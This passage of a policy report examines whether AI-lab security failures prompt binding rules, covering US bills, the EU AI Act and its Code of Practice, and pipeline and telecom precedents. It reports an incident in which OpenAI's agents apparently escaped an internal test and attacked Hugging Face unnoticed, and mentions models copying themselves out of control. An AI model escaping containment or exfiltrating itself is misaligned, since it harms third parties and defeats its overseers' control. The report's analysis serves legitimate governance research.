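Also on 23 July, Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models, and to report incidents to the government, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown.

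Politico and a second article, reproduced in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), both note that the bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure, which satisfies the order test. The bill also fits the failure fairly well, though a lab can't use a switch until it notices that its agents have escaped, and OpenAI didn't notice until a week after the attack ended. Independence is weak because Moran had proposed mandatory incident reports in June.

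The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, is the proposal most clearly linked to the breach. They cited Hugging Face as an example of how AI systems can launch cyberattacks without people noticing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Such guidelines don't normally bind companies, so the bill would probably not produce a mandate.

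#### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would be binding. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September and formally introduced it on 10 November, when it went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Several accounts, including Mills and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, date the introduction to 18 September, which is probably wrong. MeriTalk also gives separate announcement and introduction dates for a companion bill, so a simple mistake on its part is less likely.

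Developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

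The bill came soon after a summer of incidents, and Gottheimer said that "warning signs" were "flashing red". But the NSA would examine what a model can do for its users, and the published descriptions mention no requirement that the lab protect the weights or isolate its tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, possibly months before such a review would begin. The bill looks more like a response to capabilities, which Leopold Aschenbrenner says move officials to act, than a response to poor security.

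#### Old bills with a new argument

The letter from ten House members shows how a breach can help bills that have little to do with it. The signers, led by Don Beyer and including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, cited the attack on Hugging Face and argued that voluntary self-reporting was not enough.

They then asked House leaders to speed up bills that committees had already approved, along with Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would require companies to publish information about their training data and algorithms. Another bill they listed concerns AI's effects on the environment. Neither bill would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test. The letter easily passes the attribution test, but most of what they requested fails on fit and independence.

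On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" demanded a strong response. They asked for enforceable standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and they asked Congress not to replace strong state rules with a weaker federal law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

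Senator Brian Schatz, who had questioned OpenAI about the forum breach in 2024, joined Mark Warner and Andy Kim in proposing an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) lists the bill among efforts that followed growing voter anxiety and executives' warnings about rogue agents.

Congress had little time to act on any of this. WLRN reported that the House had only one week left in session, in mid-September, before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed. On this point, events in the months after the attack support *AI 2027*, in which Congress plays no role.

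### Defence bills and Pentagon contracts

In *AI 2027*, the government acts through defence contracts. Congress can shape such contracts through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include the framework in its contracts. The framework must cover risks such as insider threats and theft.

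This provision is the closest federal law comes to the contract requirements in the scenario, but in it Congress instructs the Pentagon. A supplier has a duty only once the terms are in its own contract, so a lab that sells nothing to the military has none. The provision also covers risks to the Pentagon from AI it has acquired, so it would not obviously have protected OpenAI's forum or Google's chip designs. The provision has no visible link to either theft.

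Negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 were continuing on 1 December, so the bill had not yet imposed any security terms. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Disputes over total spending and military action against Iran held up a final version (Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*).

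A different scandal did affect those negotiations. In late October, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the affair strengthened a bipartisan push to add stricter limits on chip sales to China to the defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. Congress can evidently move towards binding rules soon after a security scandal, at least when it has bills ready. However, the proposals would restrict chip sales and would not require AI labs to improve their security.

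#### A reporting duty for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

S. 5601, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, is the proposed rule that best fits insider theft. It would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff, limit access, deal with insider threats and prevent the theft of weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would submit this information with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected espionage, unauthorised access and theft affecting the security of their models, within 72 hours if the incident poses an acute national security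 risk.

The bill is mainly about disclosure. The Pentagon would learn how well a lab protects its weights, but the bill, as described, would not set a minimum standard. The Pentagon could still take its business elsewhere if it learned that a lab's defences were weak, and few labs would want to lose contracts of that size. The bill's definition is also broader than the FRONTIER Act's. Espionage that affects a model's security could count even if nobody touches the weights, so an incident like the 2023 forum breach might be reportable.

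The senators introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026, the day before OpenAI staff found the hidden microphone in their conference room. The public learned of the arrest two weeks after the discovery. Anyone who saw only the October headlines about the bill and the device might wrongly assume that the device had prompted the bill.

Banks said adversaries were working to "steal our most sensitive technology and exploit any weak link". Gillibrand's notification system came from a bill she had introduced in June, so the July attack can't have prompted it either. S. 5601 was sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee and had not become law by early December. If Congress later adds the bill to a defence act and cites the microphone, the verdict would be "contributed", because the proposal already existed.

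### The EU AI Act

The European Union imposed a binding duty to secure advanced models before any American state did. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure.

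The Act requires adequate security, not merely a description of it. It doesn't define "adequate", but one of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law) mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised access and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Most of the American measures leave out algorithms, which Aschenbrenner considered the more urgent worry.

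Providers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines these incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of weights that has not yet caused harm therefore fits the definition poorly, much as it does in California.

#### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers the security of model weights in more detail than any American law. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must decide which attackers, including insiders, its defences should stop. It should track every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them and have outsiders test the defences. The Code also covers the risk that a model copies itself out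 of the company's control.

Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been injured. The Code expressly includes the removal of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself.

The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with Article 55 but can show this another way. A signatory that broke the Code would not automatically break the law, but it would give the regulator a good reason to look more closely. The Code is stronger than the White House Accord because it is attached to a binding duty.

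#### The tests

Negotiators settled the main terms of the EU AI Act in December 2023, before the public knew about the Ding case or OpenAI's forum breach, so neither can have triggered it. The LLaMA leak was already public, and the recital's mention of leaks is consistent with it. But LLaMA was far below the Act's computing threshold, and the Act does not mention the leak, so this report rates it "no link" as well.

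The Code came later, and its measures against insiders match part of what went wrong at Google. But the drafters had plenty of other reasons to include them, such as RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, and the Code does not mention Ding. If the Code is counted together with the binding duty behind it, his case and the Code "coincided". That is a generous reading, because Ding took designs for computers, while the Code protects models.

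#### Enforcement from August 2026

Providers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the article until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and impose fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores a formal request for information or answers it falsely, so such a request has more force than the letter US senators sent OpenAI in 2024.

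The Commission gained these powers on a date set in the 2024 law, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a French-American company. It would have gained them that day regardless of how OpenAI's test went.

An information request sent to a lab that August would pass the order test, but its date alone would be weak evidence that the attack prompted it, because a regulator with new powers has an obvious reason to begin by asking companies how they comply. A request that mentioned the attack would pass the attribution test, and detailed questions about how OpenAI isolates agents during tests would be good evidence of fit. Questions to every major provider about general compliance would instead suggest that the regulator was acting because its new powers had taken effect. Even a request clearly prompted by the attack would use an existing power to check an existing duty, neither of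 which the attack could have caused.

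## Why breaches produced mandates in other industries

A ransomware attack on an American fuel pipeline in May 2021 passed all four tests for triggering a mandate, and the first binding rules followed within 20 days. No security failure at an AI company has passed all four. The outcomes differed partly because of the harm the pipeline attack did and partly because of what the government already had in place.

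### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its business computers and shut down its whole 5,500-mile system as a precaution. The shutdown halted the flow of more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day for nearly a week and caused price spikes, panic buying and regional shortages (S&P Global, *Pipeline operators must start reporting cyberattacks to government*, 2021). More than 10,000 petrol stations ran dry (Morrison Foerster, *TSA Requires Pipeline Operators to Meet Cybersecurity Requirements, Threatens Fines*).

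The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, was also responsible for pipeline security. Congress had authorised it to regulate pipeline security in 2007, but TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The 2018 version of the guidelines stated that it imposed no requirements on anyone.

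TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May under an emergency power that lets it make rules without public notice or comment when its head decides that transport security needs them immediately. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it, and the board ratified this one on 3 July.

The May directive applied to pipelines that TSA had told their owners were critical. Sinclair, a co-author of a legal summary, lists the volume a pipeline carries and its service to other critical sectors among the factors. The owners had three duties, which the National Security Archive (2021) sets out:

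- report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours of identifying them;
- appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour;
- compare their practices with TSA's guidelines and report any gaps, with a plan for fixing them.

A second directive, issued on 19 July, required specific protections against ransomware and other known threats, a plan for responding to an attack, and a yearly outside review of network design. The attack on the fuel company also led to binding rules in other industries. During 2021, TSA extended the May duties to high-risk railways, airports and aircraft operators, according to *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), a notice from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department.

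### What the industry objected to and what TSA changed

The industry did not oppose regulation outright. According to Daily Energy Insider's *American Gas Association backs new TSA regulations for pipeline security*, the association supported the intent of the May directive, and its security director, Kimberly Denbow, said TSA was "headed in the right direction". Denbow (2024) told Congress that the association's board had passed a resolution in 2021 supporting reasonable cybersecurity regulation.

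The July directive met much more resistance. In an August letter to TSA, published by GPA Midstream (2021), seven trade associations complained that the directive imposed detailed technical rules on short deadlines without a proper chance to comment. They feared that operators might have to choose between complying and running their pipelines safely. Some operators could not tell whether the rules covered their finance and personnel networks. TSA's head had told senators that the urgency was based on further threat intelligence, but most of the affected companies had not seen it.

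Pipeline associations argued in a second letter, also published by GPA Midstream (2021), that compliance was taking resources away from preventing attacks. Senator Marsha Blackburn raised the concern that companies might have to replace thousands of pieces of equipment without being able to obtain replacements, according to JD Supra's *TSA's Pipeline of Cybersecurity*.

TSA later eased many of its requirements. In December 2021 it changed the deadlines for installing software updates, and in May 2022 it extended the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24. In July 2022 it replaced most of the detailed instructions with four results that operators had to achieve, in response to feedback that many of the old requirements were unworkable, according to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022). For example, a pipeline's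 controls must be able to keep running safely after attackers get into the business network. Operators choose how to achieve these results, but TSA has to approve their plans.

A permanent rule was harder to write. In February 2025, nearly four years after the attack, the American Gas Association (2025) was still objecting that parts of TSA's proposal were unattainable and too prescriptive. Its objections were about the rule's design, and every revision had kept the duty to protect the pipelines.

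### The four tests

Both TSA directives clearly came after the nationally known Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The evidence that the attack prompted them is equally strong, since DHS's official notice, *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), states that TSA acted "in response to the attack on Colonial Pipeline".

The May directive fits the Colonial breach only moderately well. Late reporting was not Colonial's main failing, because the company contacted the FBI on the day of the attack. Its chief executive told senators that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The July directive fits much better because it required defences against ransomware. The 2022 version fits best, because the attack stopped the fuel without reaching the pipeline's controls.

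Independence from other causes is less certain. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), people had called for mandatory pipeline standards for years, and some lawmakers wanted to give the job to the Department of Energy instead. The undisclosed intelligence may also have influenced the July directive. But TSA had left its guidelines voluntary for more than a decade after getting the power to regulate, and it changed course within three weeks of the attack. It had also said in May that it was considering further mandatory measures (TSA, *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators*, 2021). The verdict is "triggered", with a small reservation about the July directive.

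### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into major American telephone and internet companies. The public learned of the breaches from press reports in autumn 2024, and by the end of that year the White House had counted nine victim companies. The hackers had taken call records in bulk, listened in on some officials and political figures, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps.

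The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications carriers, had no general law on their cybersecurity. It did have the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires carriers to make court-ordered wiretaps possible and to prevent unauthorised ones. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the FCC ruled that this law also obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed requiring carriers to certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks.

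The ruling largely meets the four tests. It came after the disclosure, named Salt Typhoon and addressed the weakness, though in general terms. Little evidence suggests that the FCC would have read the 1994 law this way without the intrusions. If its legal basis was sound, the ruling was a security mandate triggered by a breach.

The ruling lasted ten months, until 20 November 2025, when the FCC, now under Republican chairman Brendan Carr, voted 2–1 to withdraw it and the proposal. The majority said the ruling was based on a misreading of the law and would not have worked, and cited improvements that carriers had voluntarily agreed to make. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, objected that promises without enforcement would not stop state-sponsored hackers. The FCC is not known to have used the ruling against any carrier.

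The breach arguably harmed national security more than the Colonial attack did, since a foreign government had reached the systems used for wiretaps. But customers' phones kept working, so most customers had probably never heard of the protection that the reversal removed. Weakening pipeline security a year after the fuel shortages would have been much harder to defend. The FCC's legal basis was also weaker than TSA's, and the new majority cited that in withdrawing the ruling.

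### What RAND found in other regulated industries

Colonial and Salt Typhoon are only two cases. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) looks more widely at how the United States makes companies in sensitive industries adopt security standards and what that might mean for AI labs. It compares seven regimes (an eighth, for cloud services sold to the government, appears only in part of the study). It also draws on other research and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few of them worked at AI labs at the time.

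| Regime | What came before it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Repeated blackouts | Voluntary at first, then a 2005 law |
| Payment cards | Widespread fraud | Industry agreement |
| Health records | Theft of records and the move to digital files | Federal law |
| Chemical plants | Fear of theft or sabotage | Federal law, which expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear power | Fear of a radioactive release | Federal law |
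| Classified information held by contractors | The government's need to share secrets | Executive order and contracts |
| Defence information held by contractors | The government's need to share sensitive data | Contracts |

Incidents helped produce the first three regimes, and the other four were preventive. One of the three, the payment card rules, is not a mandate in the sense used here because the industry wrote the rules and enforces them itself. The other two cover health records, where incidents were only part of the reason for the mandate, and the electricity grid.

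The grid's rules took much longer than TSA's because no regulator already had the power to impose them. The first major blackout, in 1965, cut off more than 30 million people and led to voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. The industry body in charge of the standards eventually asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress granted it in 2005, 40 years after the first major blackout and two years after the largest in the grid's history.

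Officials imposed the four preventive regimes without waiting for a disaster at the companies concerned. This fits poorly with the scenario in *AI 2027* and better with Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that governments act once they understand how dangerous a technology is. But everyone could see what a nuclear accident might do. Mitch and colleagues point out that there is little precedent for a lapse in an AI lab's security causing serious harm to society, so the decision to impose mandates on AI labs depends heavily on how dangerous officials believe the models to be.

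The RAND study does not recommend one policy for AI. It describes four and rates them on security, likely compliance and the burden on companies:

1. Congress could create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set security standards for high-risk developers, inspect them, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations if necessary. This offers the most security and imposes the greatest burden.
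2. The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its standards. Companies that did not want its business could ignore them.
3. The industry could certify its own members, as the payment card industry does. Companies would know the technical problems well, but they might set an easy standard.
4. The government could share intelligence and expertise and leave companies to regulate themselves. This costs them the least and offers the least security.

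The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would set federal minimum standards, resembles the first option. The White House Accord is closest to the fourth but adds outside audits.

Mitch and colleagues could not tell which type of regime worked best because there was too little public data on how secure the companies in these industries were. Their evidence shows much more clearly how governments get companies to comply than whether compliance keeps attackers out.

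### Four conditions for a mandate

Four conditions stand out in these cases. The first is harm that the public can see. Drivers and households noticed the fuel shortage and the blackouts for themselves, which made it hard for officials to do nothing.

A regulator also needs legal authority it can use immediately. TSA had it, the FCC had to interpret an old wiretapping law broadly, and the grid's standards body had to wait for Congress to grant it.

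Prompt disclosure makes a mandate more likely because the urgency that follows a breach fades. Colonial Pipeline could not have hidden the closure of a major fuel pipeline, so TSA acted while people still remembered the queues at gas stations.

The last condition is an agreed standard. In May 2021, TSA could measure companies against its existing voluntary guidelines. Congress could likewise make the grid's existing standards binding. But in July 2021, TSA had to write detailed requirements quickly, and it spent the next year revising them.

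| Condition | Colonial Pipeline | Thefts from AI companies | Containment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible public harm | Fuel shortages in many states | Almost none | Little, and mostly to other companies |
| Power already in hand | Clear, with an emergency procedure | Uncertain; export law might cover foreigners' access to weights | Uncertain; the FTC can act against individual companies |
| Prompt disclosure | The next day | Often slow; 15 months for OpenAI's forum breach | Three days for the attack on Hugging Face, weeks or months for others |
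| Agreed standard | TSA's 2018 guidelines | RAND's five security levels, which no US law has adopted | Voluntary federal practices, published in October 2026 |

AI thefts meet every condition poorly. Containment failures meet most of them somewhat better, which may be why Washington responded more strongly to them. In both cases, the government's lack of legal power is probably the most important difference from the Colonial Pipeline attack. Even if the attack on Hugging Face had caused a national emergency, no agency would have had clear power the following week to order every lab to isolate its agents.

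However, federal authority over AI lab security is better described as uncertain than nonexistent. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their security, and another president could try the same. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, may soon help with disclosure, but not with how labs run their tests.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are not a general rule. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is a counterexample. The public had seen no harm and there was no agreed standard, but officials forced the company to act within hours because they believed export law gave them the power. An official who is willing to act and has a plausible legal power may be enough for an order against one company. The other conditions probably matter more for a rule that covers a whole industry and survives a change of government.

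### Whether to act before a theft

If mandates usually follow only after visible harm, a rule on model weights may come too late, because a company cannot recover stolen weights. Several writers therefore want the government to act before that harm occurs. In the War on the Rocks article *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. He describes the case against Linwei Ding as reactive, since prosecutors can act only after a thief has gained access.

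Arnold proposes three levels of control. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate ones would have to disclose their safety tests and keep weights and new algorithms secret. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) agree in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security) that lab security is a national security responsibility and should not be left to companies.

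*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), also published in War on the Rocks, starts from the opposite problem. Writing after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Rasser wants the government to have an option between inaction and a shutdown, as his title indicates. This strengthens the case for preparing rules in advance, because an official without a suitable power may use a drastic one.

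#### The case for voluntary cooperation

Those who prefer light regulation reply that labs already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property. They add that mandates could burden smaller companies and slow American labs while Chinese labs face no similar rules. In a blog post, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, makes a practical case for a light approach. It argues that comprehensive regulation may be years away, but agencies can already share intelligence about attackers, pass on what they know about running secure facilities and help write best practices. CSET also suggests that Congress may have to require disclosure if companies withhold important information.

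The best reply from supporters of mandates is that labs' incentives to invest in security are real but too weak. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The flaw might not reduce the company's profits at all in peacetime. A lab that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't. A rule that binds every American lab removes that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against Chinese ones.

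Officials enforcing the health records law at first relied largely on organisations to assess themselves. Mitch and colleagues report that officials found widespread non-compliance when they began to audit a sample. Defence contractors also vouched for their own security, and a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as a second login step. These examples are evidence against trusting AI labs' own statements about their security. They also suggest that mandates are weak without audits, since both groups were already under binding rules and failed to follow them until somebody checked.

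The pipeline case is less conclusive. Voluntary guidelines did not prevent the attack on Colonial, but nobody can show that a mandate would have. The July directive is also the best evidence for opponents of early rules, because TSA wrote it in a hurry and had to replace much of it within a year. A defender of mandates could answer that haste caused those mistakes, and that regulators can avoid them by writing the rules before an emergency.

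#### The risk of too much control

Some critics worry less about cost than about what the government would do with its new powers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of powerful AI for security reasons, and he thinks the risks behind that decision are real. But he warns that it could give control to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to prepare before a crisis but avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

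The letter to Anthropic makes this a serious objection. But the objection applies much less to a narrow duty to protect weights or report their theft, with clear limits and a right of appeal, than to Arnold's plan to classify whole models. Officials can also still act if the law is left vague.

Supporters of strict mandates face a harder problem, because labs could not yet comply with the strictest one. According to the Institute for Progress, no existing facility can both run frontier models at full scale and defend them against the most capable states. The institute proposes a two-to-three-year national effort to develop the necessary hardware, software, vetting and buildings. The government would own the most secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Officials could decide later whether to require labs to use the results, reward them for doing so or leave the choice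 to them.

This would give the government two of the things TSA had in 2021, a tested standard and companies able to meet it, but not the legal power to enforce it. If Congress put off deciding whether to grant that power until after a theft, an agency could have the right defences ready and still be unable to order a lab to adopt them.
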